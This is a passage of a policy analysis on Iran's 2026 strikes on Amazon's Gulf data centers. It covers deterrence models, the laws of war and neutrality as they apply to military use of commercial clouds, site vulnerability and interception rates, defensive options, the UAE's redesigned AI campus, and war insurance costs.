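Still, the war was an unusually hard test for the shield, which depends on the threat of extra punishment. R, the harm from the patron's response in the earlier inequality, shrinks once the patron is already bombing the attacker. In the example of Host A, the invented country that its data center protected in peacetime, the adversary expected to gain 30 from an attack and lose 46. Of that loss, 40 came from a 50 percent chance of a response that would do 80 in harm. If the patron is already bombing the adversary and can add only 20 more, the expected loss falls to 16, which is less than the gain, so the adversary has reason to attack. Iran also had almost nothing of its own to lose in the data centers.

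Gulf governments had expected Washington to respond if someone else started a war, but instead it helped start the war that brought the missiles. In May 2025, Trump toured the region with technology executives including OpenAI's Sam Altman and Amazon's Andy Jassy (Liu and Eadicicco, *Trump helped build the Middle East’s AI ambitions*). The American investments that followed did not stop him from going to war within drone range of them nine months after the tour. He may have thought Iran would leave them alone, or he may have considered the possible loss acceptable. In either case, a host cannot count on its data centers to make its patron cautious.

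It doesn't follow that the data centers caused the attacks. Both countries host American forces, and Iran struck many targets that had nothing to do with computing. Fortune noted a reported strike on Dubai's Jebel Ali port on March 1, the same day as the first Amazon fire. By Soliman's figures, about 400 Iranian missiles and drones got through up to May 6, and publicly known hits on data centers make up roughly one in a hundred of those.

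Even with that small share, the data centers could have added risk, because a few strikes can do a lot of harm. But Iran had a limited number of drones, and each one it sent to an Amazon site left one fewer to send to a port. Once the war had begun, the data centers may have had more effect on which buildings burned than on how many.

The evidence that Iran chose Amazon over other data centers is stronger. DW cites industry estimates that between 35 and 58 data centers operate in the UAE. Even if Amazon ran nine of 35, two data centers picked at random would both be Amazon's only about 6 percent of the time. The chance would be lower if Amazon ran fewer or its competitors ran more. This supports the view that the owner's nationality or fame influenced the choice. The evidence would be weaker if other operators had damage they didn't report, since Amazon publishes its outages and many smaller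 companies don't.

The March strikes are strong evidence against the view that data centers deter attacks even in wartime, but they do little to show whether data centers attract attacks or make no difference. An example with invented percentages shows why. Suppose a person began by giving equal odds to three views: that data centers deter attacks even in wartime, that they make no difference, and that they attract attacks. If those views implied a 10, 60 and 80 percent chance of strikes like these, the person should now give them about 7, 40 and 53 percent. The strikes are a poor test of whether data centers protect a country in peacetime, because they happened during a war that the patron helped to start.

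### Whether Iran got what it wanted

Soliman argues that the strikes failed in their purpose. The Gulf still has its money, cheap energy and location, and its governments insist they will not slow down. In early May the UAE's ambassador in Washington said of American technology that "we're doubling down on it". Brookfield, a large investment company, confirmed that its $20 billion data center partnership with Qatar's state fund would go ahead. Soliman also cites South Korea, which built up heavy industry after the United States announced a partial troop withdrawal, and Taiwan, which built the world's leading chip industry under threat of invasion.

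Those examples show that a threatened government may invest more at home, but it has no choice of location, whereas a foreign company can go elsewhere. Soliman accepts that American hyperscalers tolerate less damage than Gulf governments, and that some were waiting to see how the war developed. In July he repeated his argument against moving AI work out of the region in *Iranian Attacks Need Not Change the Gulf’s AI Ambitions* (Soliman, 2026), published five days before the IRGC announced its cruise missile attack. Both pieces came before Amazon declared customers' data unrecoverable.

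Just Security sees the same events as a warning to investors. The war has disrupted ports and delayed materials, eroding the speed that was the Gulf's main advantage and reducing the expected profit. It also rejects the hope that AI deals would commit the United States to defending the Gulf, since Abu Dhabi and Riyadh are instead dealing with the consequences of a war that the United States led. It notes that the Emirati investor MGX has put more money into a data center near Paris, though that may reflect a wish for options outside the American and Chinese systems as much as fear of Iran.

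The two accounts conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because Soliman mostly describes what Gulf governments intend and Just Security mostly describes what companies can expect to earn. Just Security agrees that construction of Stargate UAE continued despite the fighting. The UAE has not abandoned its five-gigawatt project, although Reuters reports that it will probably spread the later phases over several sites. Iran has therefore failed to stop the Gulf's AI program, but it has made the program more expensive and left Bahrain without a working Amazon region for most of a year.

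The effect on American companies is less certain. OpenAI had agreed to take one gigawatt, a fifth of the Abu Dhabi project, but in September it still had not signed a lease and the deal appeared to have stalled, according to the Wall Street Journal's *The Gulf’s AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026). OpenAI did not comment to the Journal, but a few days earlier it had told Reuters that it was making "good progress" with the UAE, and G42 said that work was going as planned.

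Stargate had been public for nine months before the war without a signed lease, and slow American export approvals had been holding back the chips, so Iranian drones alone don't explain why the lease is still unsigned. The attacks do give OpenAI a good reason to wait or to ask for better terms. If it eventually takes less space, or none, Iran will have weakened the protection Stargate gives Abu Dhabi without hitting the site, because the United States will have less to lose there and less reason to defend the emirate.

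## Military use of commercial clouds and the law on attacking them

Iran justified its attacks on Amazon's Gulf data centers by saying that American forces used them. Under the laws of war, military use can make a civilian building a lawful target. A host country therefore has reason to care what a foreign company's data centers are used for, although it may have no way of finding out.

### How armies use commercial clouds

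Armed forces rent computing power because their sensors collect more data than their own servers can process. In December 2022 the Pentagon awarded its main cloud contract, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle.

Some of the Pentagon's computing runs in buildings that serve no other customers. The Intercept (2026) reports that Microsoft reserves two cloud regions, in Iowa and Northern Virginia, for the Defense Department. Amazon has similar regions at undisclosed locations. Other military work runs in buildings shared with civilian customers. Google says the Pentagon uses its ordinary public cloud as well as smaller networks with no connection to the internet. *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026) explains that software in a shared building can keep an army's files separate from a bank's while both depend on the same hardware.

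An army's data can also be stored far from the fighting. *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, by Klaudia Klonowska and Michael Schmitt in Just Security, cites reports that an Israeli intelligence unit stored intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft servers in the Netherlands. Microsoft cut off the unit's access in 2025.

Buzatu (2026), in *Bombing Clouds*, cites a Washington Post report that AI systems helped American forces identify, locate and prioritize about 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the Iran campaign. American forces also reportedly used Claude, Anthropic's language model. Murphy writes in *Why Iran targeted Amazon data centers* that such tools run in data centers rather than on planes or ships. Fortune reports that the US military runs Claude on Amazon's cloud for some intelligence work.

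Iran said the Gulf sites hosted American systems for intelligence analysis and war simulations, but no public evidence confirms this. American rules make it less likely, because the Pentagon's cloud contractors must keep its data in the United States unless the servers are on military premises or an authorized official approves an exception. But officials may have approved one, and another country's armed forces may have used the sites.

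Klonowska and Schmitt think any military use was more likely to be running AI than storing data, because armies put computing close to the fighting to get fast responses. That reasoning applies better to systems that guide weapons than to software that helps an analyst review a list of targets, where a short delay hardly matters.

### The test for a lawful target

The standard definition of a lawful target is in Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. The UAE and Bahrain are parties to the protocol, but Iran, Israel and the United States are not. Iran's strikes therefore fell under customary law, the rules that bind states, whether or not they have signed a treaty, because states generally follow them as law. This makes little difference to the definition, since the US Defense Department's manual uses the same one.

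A building is a military objective only if it meets two conditions at the time of the attack. It must make an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying or disabling it must offer a definite military advantage. Any building that fails either condition is civilian.

For data centers, the important words are "use", meaning what the site does now, and "purpose", meaning what its users intend it to do later. A contract between Amazon and the Pentagon isn't enough, because the building itself has to do the military work. Klonowska and Schmitt consider this requirement fairly easy to meet. Storing intelligence, planning operations or running military AI would meet it, but keeping the personnel records of park rangers employed by the US Army Corps of Engineers would not. Lawyers disagree about how closely the work must relate to combat.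 Under the American manual, the contribution need not be direct or proximate, while a study group of the International Law Association requires a "proximate nexus" between the object and the fighting.

A definite advantage is one the attacker can identify, not just hope for. Backups complicate this, because an army with copies of its data elsewhere loses little if one data center is destroyed. *Clouds of war* (2026), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, argues that an attacker should assess the advantage without considering backups. Klonowska and Schmitt agree that the data center remains a military objective, but they would consider backups later, when the attacker weighs its advantage against the harm to civilians.

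The attacker must do everything feasible to check these facts beforehand and, under the prevailing view, must treat the building as civilian if doubt remains. Iranian state television said the March strikes were meant "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting the enemy. If that was the aim, the strikes were unlawful, because an attacker may not bomb a building to find out what it does. Klonowska and Schmitt think Iran more likely suspected military use and attacked without being sure.

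The law limits attacks even on a confirmed military objective. Under the rule of proportionality, an attack is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians and civilian property is excessive compared with the military advantage. The attacker must also take feasible precautions to reduce that harm, for example by choosing a different weapon or hitting only one part of the site.

A party to a conflict must also take feasible steps to protect civilians under its own control from attack, including keeping military objectives away from them. Moffet and Travers (2026), in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, compare a shared data center to a munitions factory in a residential area and argue that states must physically separate military from civilian sites. Most other lawyers put more weight on the word "feasible". *Preventing ICT Threats to Civilian Populations in Times of Armed Conflict* (2026), a working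 paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross, calls for physical or technical separation where feasible.

### A site with no military work

An adversary may not lawfully attack a data center that does no military work, whoever owns it. Amazon's Pentagon contracts do not make an Amazon building that serves only shops and banks a lawful target.

Most published commentators think the March strikes were probably unlawful on this ground, though their confidence varies. Moffet and Travers call them likely war crimes. Vincent Boulanin, a researcher at the Stockholm peace institute SIPRI, said in Euronews' *Data centres are the new target in modern warfare during Iran war* (2026) that the sites were very likely purely civilian. Klonowska and Schmitt decline to give a final verdict without knowing what the servers did, and Buzatu is similarly cautious.

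That caution may be excessive. Whether an attack is lawful depends on what the attacker had good reason to believe at the time. If Iran did not know who was using the buildings, as RUSI thinks very likely, the strikes were probably unlawful even if evidence of military use emerges later.

The July attack is even harder to defend, because the site in Bahrain was already disabled and was not contributing to anyone's military action. Iran would have needed evidence that American forces intended to use it once Amazon had repaired it. The IRGC said it was retaliating for a strike on a nuclear plant, but retaliation does not meet either condition.

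### A site that serves both banks and an army

If a data center runs an army's targeting software alongside a bank's payments and a hospital's records, the targeting software probably makes the whole building a military objective. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a lawyer at the Asser Institute in The Hague, told The Intercept that this is the dominant legal view. But Wen Zhou, a legal adviser at the Red Cross, writes in *Upholding IHL protections against the risks of ICT activities in armed conflict* (2026) that some military uses are too minor to have this effect.

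Lawyers disagree more sharply about the civilian servers inside. The United States and Israel do not count them as civilian property when judging proportionality, at least where an attacker cannot hit one part of a building without damaging the rest. The Red Cross does count them, and under its approach an attacker that could disable the army's servers by hacking them would have to consider doing so. Moffet and Travers go further, arguing that a missile strike on a mixed site may be indiscriminate, and therefore unlawful, because a missile cannot hit only the military servers.

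An attacker must also consider the effects of losing the site's services, though some count for much less than others. If patients might die because a hospital cannot reach its records, the attacker must take those deaths into account. According to Klonowska and Schmitt, it need not consider people's trouble reaching their bank accounts unless that leads to physical harm such as severe hunger. It is unsettled whether a system's loss of function counts by itself. The ICRC takes a broader view and wants attackers to consider all foreseeable harm to people who rely on the site for essential services.

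This leaves a legal gap that an adversary could use to put pressure on a host country. Once some military work has made a building a lawful target, the law does little to protect a payment system inside it, and freezing that system may be what the adversary wants.

### A site that trains military AI

A data center can be a lawful target while it is training a model for military use, but past training alone does not make it one. The Intercept asked Ioannis Kalpouzos, a visiting professor at Harvard Law School, about an Amazon site in Indiana with 500,000 chips, where Anthropic had developed Claude. He replied that the answer depends on what the site is doing when the bomb hits. It could be targetable, he said, if it were then improving a model that armed forces were using in the war, for instance by teaching it to classify objects. Klonowska and Schmitt agree that past training is not enough.

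A typical frontier training run falls between these examples. A company trains a general model to sell to millions of customers, probably including the Pentagon. An adversary could argue that this future use is part of the site's purpose, and the American manual does not require the military advantage to be immediate. But Klonowska and Schmitt expect the future use to be almost certain before it counts, and the army can keep using its existing model while the new one is delayed. So the argument for attacking such a site during a short war is weak. It would be stronger in a long war, or if the company had already agreed to supply the new model for combat.

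If a training site qualified as a military objective, proportionality would protect it less than it protects a mixed site. Few civilians depend on an unfinished model, so the harm to weigh would mainly be injuries to staff and neighbors and damage to nearby property. A remote campus used only for training would be the easiest large data center to attack lawfully.

Some critics want stronger protection than these rules give. SMEX, a digital rights group based in Beirut, argues that nobody should consider data centers lawful targets, but it also wants governments and operators to take precautions to keep data centers from becoming targets. *The world's internet infrastructure is under threat* (Inverarity, 2026) calls for a new international legal framework. The current diplomatic effort is more modest. A group of states working with the Red Cross planned to produce a document by the end of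 2026 on how the existing rules apply to digital technology.

### Neutrality when a belligerent computes on a host's soil

A country that stays out of a war can normally expect the warring states (belligerents) to leave its territory alone. The *Convention (V) respecting the Rights and Duties of Neutral Powers and Persons* (1907), one of the Hague Conventions, calls neutral territory "inviolable". In return, a neutral country must not let belligerents move troops or munitions across its land.

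The convention's rules on communications equipment come close to the problem of data centers. Article 3 forbids a belligerent to set up a wireless station on neutral soil to communicate with its forces. It also forbids a belligerent to use a station it built there before the war for purely military purposes, if the station has never been open to the public. Article 8 makes a broad exception for ordinary networks. A neutral country need not stop belligerents from using telegraph or telephone cables or wireless equipment, even if private companies own them. If it does restrict such use, Article 9 requires it to treat both sides alike and make sure the companies do too.

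By its own terms, the convention applies only between its parties, and only if every belligerent has joined. The Gulf states have not joined, as Kudrin (2026) notes in *The U.S.-Iran War*, so any duties they have must come from customary law. Many scholars think the main rules are customary. Tang (2026) describes two objections in *Mandatory Neutrality Law*: that the UN Charter no longer permits a binding duty of neutrality, and that states have stopped observing such a duty.

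It is unclear whether a data center counts as an ordinary network under Article 8. *Neutrality*, from CCDCOE, a NATO-affiliated cyber defense center in Estonia, collects governments' views, most of which concern data passing through a country. The United States generally considers it lawful for belligerents to use publicly available communications infrastructure. France and Costa Rica also let a neutral country ignore belligerents that merely communicate over its networks, but they expect it to prevent belligerents from using its digital infrastructure for hostile purposes. The Czech Republic says a neutral country may not let a belligerent use any digital infrastructure on its territory for military purposes, except open networks such as the internet.

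A server used to pick targets does more than carry messages. Under the Czech reading, a host country that knowingly allowed this would violate its neutrality, and the French and Costa Rican positions probably lead to the same result. Knowledge matters because constant monitoring would be impractical and intrusive. Austria limits a neutral country's duty to activities it knew or should have known about. A host country could claim ignorance at first, but the claim would be less convincing after the other side had complained about a particular site.

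American data centers raise another problem under Article 9. Suppose the United States and China were at war, and American companies in a neutral country rented chips to the Pentagon but refused Chinese customers because of US export controls. The host would be letting one side use infrastructure on its soil that the other could not. Italy officially holds that a neutral state must not do this, though nobody has tested the rule on a commercial cloud.

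A violation would not make the whole country a lawful target. Kudrin cites a manual on air and missile warfare that permits the injured side to use force only if the violation is serious and no other remedy would work in time, and only as far as necessary to end the violation. Redaelli and Bultrini (2026), in *Gulf States and Iran*, apply a stricter test based on the UN Charter. They argue that a state that merely supports an aggressor may owe compensation and face nonmilitary countermeasures, but that its support does not entitle the victim to use force against it. If the United States launched attacks from a Gulf base, Iran could strike that base in self-defense, but attacks on other infrastructure would be much harder to justify. By the same reasoning, Iran could lawfully attack a data center in a host country that had stayed out of the war only if the attacks on Iran depended heavily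 on that data center's computing.

Data centers probably made little difference to the legal position of the Gulf states. Redaelli and Bultrini explain that these states could not have been strictly neutral without closing the American bases and interning the troops. They call the states "non-belligerent", a status between neutrality and war. The term was also used for Italy and Germany when they supported the 2003 invasion of Iraq without joining it. In the abstract of an Iranian law journal article, *Neutrality in the International Law of Armed Conflict* (2026), Iran's claim of self-defense likewise rests on the American bases. But for a country that hosts data centers but no foreign troops, military computing could be an adversary's only legal grievance against it.

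### Whether separating military work makes a host safer

A host could ban foreign military work from its commercial data centers, or require the companies to keep it in separate buildings. Klonowska and Schmitt describe several levels of separation. South Korea has a dedicated defense data center, and North Korean attacks on it in 2017 did not affect civilian services. Amazon makes self-contained modules that the Pentagon can place away from civilian servers. If an army must share a building with civilian users, it can at least avoid buildings that hold health or banking data.

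Each option has drawbacks. Israel says commercial clouds give it capabilities that government data centers can't match. Hickey and colleagues, lawyers at Mayer Brown, warn that it is often not feasible for companies to fully separate military and civilian use, since a government may buy the same product as everyone else. A ban on military use would also be hard to enforce, because a host government would probably know less than the cloud company about how a military uses the service. The Intercept reported that Google executives worried they would be unable to tell how Israel's military was using their cloud.

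The adversary also has to believe that the separation is real. RUSI points out that armed forces cannot reliably tell whether an enemy uses a particular hyperscale site, or how heavily. Inspectors from a country that both sides trust might help, but companies would be reluctant to show them customers' workloads, and an army could move its own workloads to the site after the inspectors left.

Even if the adversary believed a ban on military use, the ban would remove only the military part of B, the adversary's gain from a successful attack. The adversary would still gain from frightening investors or hitting a famous American company. The ban could also reduce q, the chance of an American response, because Washington has less reason to defend servers that its forces don't use.

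The next example returns to Host B, the invented country whose data center made it less safe. As before, p is 0.5, S is 3 and R is 80. Suppose 20 of the 60 in B comes from the adversary's suspicion that the site is used for military work.

| | B | q | Expected gain (p × B) | Expected cost (S + q × R) | Does an attack pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ban, military work suspected | 60 | 0.25 | 30 | 23 | Yes, by 7 |
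| Ban, half believed | 50 | 0.25 | 25 | 23 | Yes, by 2 |
| Ban, fully believed | 40 | 0.25 | 20 | 23 | No, short by 3 |
| Ban, fully believed, patron less committed | 40 | 0.20 | 20 | 19 | Yes, by 1 |

With these numbers, a ban prevents the attack only if the adversary fully believes it and the patron stays nearly as committed as before. A ban would protect better against an adversary that chose targets mainly for their military effect than it would have against Iran.

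Hickey and colleagues also advise companies to publicize the civilian nature of their sites and the harm that an attack would cause. A law-abiding adversary would have to take this information into account, but one that wanted to cause disruption would see a list of the banks and hospitals that depend on a building as a reason to attack it.

Moving military work into a separate building on the host's soil protects civilians better than sharing a commercial site does, and it may draw attacks away from that site. The Intercept makes a similar comparison with Cold War missile silos, which would have drawn Soviet warheads toward sparsely populated parts of the United States. But the separate building would be a clearer military objective, and in a neutral country it would resemble the closed military station that Article 3 forbids much more than a public cloud does.

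A complete ban avoids that problem and may lose the host little business, because the Pentagon already keeps most of its cloud data in the United States or on its own bases. Even if an adversary doubted the ban, it would weaken the adversary's legal excuse for an attack and make it easier for the host to win support from other governments afterwards.

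## How vulnerable data centers are and what protecting them costs

Keeping military work out of a data center may persuade a law-abiding adversary to spare it, but it gives the building no physical protection. A host that doubts its adversary will obey the law can use deterrence by denial, which means lowering p, the chance that an attack succeeds. These defenses work whatever the patron does.

### Why the sites are exposed

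Operators design data centers to withstand burglars, bad weather and broken equipment. According to *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026), Amazon's guards, fences and cameras keep out intruders but not missiles. The buildings are too large to hide easily, and they can't be moved. Brookings says a large computing cluster can go offline if it loses power or cooling, even if the chips are unharmed.

The length of an outage therefore depends only loosely on how much an attack destroys. At one Amazon site in the UAE, the March strikes knocked out more than a dozen racks of cloud servers and left over an inch of water on the floor, according to a Business Insider report cited in CRN's *Drone Strikes Hit AWS Data Centers 'Due To' Middle East Conflict*. Another site shut down after an indirect impact that caused only a small fire. Backup generators don't always keep a site running. According to an Amazon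 notice quoted by 404 Media, firefighters cut the power to both a burning data center and its generators.

### Why the backup zones failed together

Chan reports that the availability zones within an Amazon region all lie within 100 kilometers of each other, which keeps the delay between them very short. They are usually far enough apart to back each other up during a fire or a local power cut, but an enemy that can reach one zone can usually reach the others.

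The design relies on accidents in separate zones being mostly independent. Suppose each of three zones has a 1 percent chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing at least two zones that year is about 0.03 percent. Now suppose instead that the only danger is a war, which has a 2 percent chance of breaking out that year and would give the enemy a 50 percent chance of disabling each zone. Each zone still has a 1 percent chance of failing, but the chance of losing at least two rises to 1 percent, more than 30 times as high.

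Christian (2026), in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, calls the strikes on Amazon simultaneous, but they didn't need to be. The two hits in the UAE came more than half a day apart, and Bahrain's second zone failed a month after its first. A damaged zone takes months to repair, which gives an attacker plenty of time to hit the backup. In September, Amazon told customers that the damage "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand", as Dalatey (2026), in *Amazon's AWS Facilities in Bahrain, UAE Still Not Restored*, reported. (AZ stands for availability zone.)

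A copy in another country would have survived, but data laws prevented some customers from keeping one. Christian, of the telecommunications research firm TeleGeography, thinks governments may have to amend these laws. Customers that keep a working copy abroad will pay considerably more for cloud services.

### What a 95 percent interception rate means for one site

According to Soliman, Iran launched 2,201 ballistic missiles and 5,208 drones up to May 6, 2026. Of these, 150 missiles (6.8 percent) and 253 drones (4.9 percent) got through. Soliman concludes that defending AI data centers is "eminently feasible at present".

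That is too optimistic for a single site, because an attacker can send many drones and may need only one to get through. If each drone has the same independent chance ℓ of getting through, the chance that at least one of n drones does so is

1 − (1 − ℓ)ⁿ

| Leak rate (ℓ) | Drones needed for an even chance that at least one gets through | Drones needed for about a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 | 229 |
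| 4.9% (the 2026 average) | 14 | 46 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 |

Forty-six drones is less than 1 percent of the number Iran launched. They would cost $2.3 million even at $50,000 each, ten times the price Joe Dominguez of Constellation mentioned to Axios. The first gigawatt of data center capacity in Abu Dhabi is a $30 billion project.

These results assume that each drone's chance of getting through is independent of the others' and that a wartime average applies to a single site. But a large salvo could use up the defenders' interceptors, making later drones more likely to get through, while a jammer that works on one drone might stop the whole group. A campus near a well-defended air base may also be better protected than average, and a remote one may be less protected. The true average may be higher than 4.9 percent, since Bellingcat found that Emirati authorities played down the effects of drone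 strikes.

A drone that gets through may still miss, or hit only a parking lot or an office. If one in five of the drones that get through disables the site, about 1 percent of all drones launched do so, and an attacker needs about 70 drones for an even chance of disabling it. Intercepted drones can also do harm. Atalan writes that shrapnel from an interception over Dubai caused limited damage to an Oracle building.

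### Four kinds of defense

A host country can protect data centers in four main ways. Soliman and Brookings discuss the costs without giving prices, so this comparison is mostly qualitative.

| Defense | Main cost | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Air defense for each site | Interceptors, guns, jammers and crews at every campus | A large enough salvo can overwhelm it, and the rest of the country gains little |
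| National air defense | The most expensive in total, but it also protects cities and bases | Some drones still get through, and data centers compete with other sites for cover |
| Hardened or underground buildings | More expensive construction and probably a later opening | The site still needs outside power and a way to release heat |
| Dispersal over several sites | Separate power, cooling and security for each | It limits the loss from a hit but does not prevent one |

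Soliman notes that defending a whole country is usually harder than defending specific sites in it. But Gulf governments need national air defenses anyway, so the extra cost of covering a data center may be small. Site defenses make more sense for a campus worth tens of billions of dollars than for a 50-megawatt building that serves local businesses.

Hardening a data center doesn't raise the cost of its computing equipment, which makes up 70 to 80 percent of the capital cost, according to estimates that Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite. The rest of a $30 billion project costs $6 billion to $9 billion. If stronger construction raised that cost by half, it would add $3 billion to $4.5 billion.

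A stronger design could also lose money by taking longer to build. In their model, a year's delay costs a 100-megawatt American site $543 million. If the loss grows in proportion to size, a one-gigawatt site would lose about $5.4 billion, more than the stronger construction would add to its cost.

Brookings doubts that hardening would reliably protect a site against a sustained swarm of cheap drones or the loss of its power supply. Philip Wray, head of property at the insurer MSIG USA, is more pessimistic. He sees data centers as giant warehouses full of expensive equipment and thinks little can harden them against bombs and drones, according to CNN's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026). He may be underestimating how well a strong roof can withstand a small drone, which carries far less explosive than a missile.

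Dispersal mainly reduces B, the adversary's gain from a successful attack. If the UAE built five one-gigawatt sites instead of one five-gigawatt campus, an attack on one site would disable at most a fifth of the total capacity. At the 2026 leak rate, an attacker would need 70 drones instead of 14 to have an even chance of getting one through at each site. But the host would have to divide its interceptors among the sites, and very large training runs are harder to organize across several places. The patron would also lose less in any one attack, so it would have less reason to respond.

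Sites in the same country are still exposed to the same war, as Amazon's backup zones were. Atalan suggests that Gulf states back each other up, with Saudi or Qatari data centers taking over if the UAE's fail. That would have helped in March, but Iran attacked several Gulf countries in the same war and could do so again. Atalan also recommends that Gulf states build backup capacity farther away, in places such as India, Singapore and the United States. Within a couple of weeks, Indian data center companies had already received customer inquiries for up to 500 megawatts. A backup in India protects an Emirati bank well but takes business away from the UAE.

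### The UAE's redesigned campus

The UAE is considering all these defenses for its five-gigawatt project. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes it as the largest of its kind outside the United States. The original plan put the whole project on one ten-square-mile campus in Abu Dhabi.

Emirati officials began reviewing that plan soon after Iran started firing at the Gulf states, according to six people who spoke to Reuters for the September article in The Straits Times. Four of them said the project would now probably become a network of data centers across the country, and that officials were considering air defenses and some underground construction. Three sources said the redesign included drone and missile interceptors and electronic jamming equipment. Another source expected blast-resistant concrete and extra backup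 power and cooling.

Officials are also considering storing the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. This would separate military servers from commercial ones, as lawyers recommend. But most of the UAE is flat desert, and its mountains are in northern and northeastern areas such as Ras Al Khaimah and Fujairah. Both are closer to Iran than Abu Dhabi is, so defenders would have less warning of an attack.

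The one-gigawatt first phase, Stargate UAE, will stay where it is, with some changes to protect it from air attack. Construction is well advanced, and Nagraj (2026) reported in *UAE–US AI Campus* on December 8 that the two buildings for the first 200 megawatts were complete. Dispersal will therefore least benefit the most exposed part of the project, whose location Iran has already publicized.

Reuters could not find out how close the new plan was to approval or how it would affect the project's cost and schedule. G42 said the project's details were under continuous review. The UAE is also considering protecting other infrastructure, and Warner (2026) reports in *UAE infrastructure moves underground* that parts of Dubai's planned new airport may go underground.

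### What war does to the economics

The Just Security article warns that a UAE data center would probably earn less than an American one. It bases this on the financial model in *The Compute Coalition*, with which it shares two authors. *The Compute Coalition* adds the war to its main estimate in two scenarios.

| | No war | Short war | Prolonged war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction delay | None | 6 months | 1 year |
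| Rise in construction costs, excluding computing equipment | None | 10% | 20% |
| War insurance, as a share of capital cost per year | None | 0.5% | 1% |
| Value of a UAE site compared with an American one | 3.5% higher | 1.7% lower | 7.8% lower |

A prolonged war would drop the UAE from first place to sixth. Phillips-Robins and colleagues call these estimates highly uncertain because good data on the war's effects are scarce.

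Delay probably accounts for most of the loss. In the model, a six-month delay costs an American site $353 million, or about 3.5 percent of its roughly $10 billion value. If it costs a UAE site as much, the delay alone eliminates the country's lead, and insurance and construction costs then put it behind. The rise in construction costs reflects only disrupted shipping. Neither scenario includes the cost of reinforced buildings or air defenses, so a company that had to pay for its own protection would do worse than the table shows.

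The UAE's lead was small to begin with. *Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?*, by the AI policy research organization GovAI, found that total costs were similar in the UAE and the United States. It also found that energy was cheaper in the United States, contrary to Soliman's claim that the Gulf has the cheapest energy in the world. GovAI did not count the time needed to connect a large site to the grid, which suggests that the UAE's lead in the other model comes mostly from speed.

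Still, an American company may accept these costs if the Gulf brings it more customers. In the model, 5 percent more revenue raises a site's value by about 8.5 percent, which is more than the short war lowers it.

### What insurers will cover

Many ordinary commercial insurance policies exclude war. Insurers can cover fires cheaply because few of their customers have one in the same year, but a war can damage many insured buildings at once. Insurers also worry about simultaneous losses from other hazards. Rosanes (2026) reports in *AI data center boom is concentrating risks brokers haven't fully mapped* that the insurance broker Howden found that 20 American locations contained about 80 percent of the data center floor space hit by severe tornadoes and hail in the past decade.

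Companies can buy separate war insurance, but the fighting made it much more expensive. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that the price in the Gulf rose nineteenfold, to $5 million for $100 million of cover, while insurers reduced the amount they would offer. At that 5 percent rate, insuring a $30 billion project would cost $1.5 billion a year, compared with $150 million in the short-war scenario.

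The scenario's lower rate is defensible as a long-run average. Before the war, the price would have been about 0.26 percent. A site that paid the wartime price of 5 percent for one year of a twelve-year life and the prewar price for the other eleven would average 0.66 percent a year. Two years at the wartime price would raise the average to about 1.05 percent, close to the rate in the prolonged-war scenario.

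The wartime price may be reasonable. An annual premium of 5 percent of the insured value covers a 1-in-20 yearly chance of total loss, before the insurer's expenses. In March, direct hits damaged two of the UAE's estimated 35 to 58 data centers, or 3 to 6 percent of them. Most hits destroy only part of a site, which would justify a lower price, but a famous American company probably faces a higher risk than the average operator.

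Some insurers won't offer cover at any price. Joe Macejak of the insurance broker Marsh told CNN that some "aren't comfortable taking on certain risks", and that some clients were reconsidering their projects. Even in safer countries, the largest campuses are worth more than insurers will readily cover. *Data centers have an insurance problem* (McDonnell, 2026) describes skeptical insurers as a new obstacle for developers in general. *Data center values outstrip insurance capacity as AI build-out accelerates* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that up to half the value of a hyperscale campus may be uninsured. The property insurer FM offers one of the largest limits available, $5 billion, according to Insurance Insider's *Data centre dispatches*. That would cover a sixth of Stargate UAE, and it is general property insurance rather than war cover.

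A government can step in where private insurers hold back, as Emily Harding of CSIS has proposed for technology companies. The United States has already done something similar for ships in the Strait of Hormuz, with a $40 billion reinsurance facility (which insures the insurers) backed by Chubb, AIG and Berkshire Hathaway, according to *War-risk insurance braces for prolonged elevated premiums as Hormuz ceasefire buckles* (Recamara, 2026). A facility of that size could cover the total loss of about one gigawatt of compute. Data centers would be harder to insure than ships because they stay in the danger zone for years, while a ship leaves within days.

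### How far defenses can replace a patron's promise

Better defenses can have the same effect as a firmer promise from the patron. In the example of Host B, the invented country whose data center made it less safe, an attacker expected to gain 30 and lose 23 when p was 0.5. The attack stops being worthwhile if p falls to about 0.38. Without better defenses, q, the chance that the patron responds, would have to rise from 0.25 to about 0.34 to deter the attack.

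But an adversary can overcome better defenses by sending more weapons. Suppose Host B's p of 0.5 comes from 14 drones at the 2026 leak rate of 4.9 percent. To bring p down to 0.38, the host must cut the leak rate to 3.4 percent. The adversary can then bring p back to 0.5 by sending six more drones, which would cost $30,000 at $5,000 each. A larger salvo doesn't similarly weaken the patron's threat to respond, and might make a response more likely. Denial therefore works best against an adversary that has few drones or needs them for other targets.

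Defenses matter most, and have to be much better, once the patron is already at war with the adversary and has little further punishment to threaten. If R, the adversary's loss from the patron's response, falls from 80 to 20, as in the earlier wartime example, the adversary's expected loss from attacking Host B falls from 23 to 8. To make the attack unattractive, Host B must then reduce p to about 0.13. Against 14 drones, that means stopping about 99 percent of them, compared with the Gulf states' rate of about 95 percent.

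Denial is therefore a useful supplement to a patron's promise but a poor replacement for one. It can make an attack smaller, shorter or less damaging even when it doesn't prevent one. The host still depends on the patron, since Gulf states buy many of their interceptors from the United States and would need more during a long war.

The host country will probably pay most of the cost of protection. Soliman wants security "priced in from the start", but if an American company has to pay for it, the company can build in Texas instead. Gulf governments already provide much of the capital for these projects and pay for national air defense. If G42 owns the chips in Abu Dhabi, it will probably have to insure them as well. The UAE would then be paying to defend computing that American companies use, although Gulf governments had hoped that hosting it would lead the United States to defend them.

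## Cyberattack, cable cutting and covert sabotage

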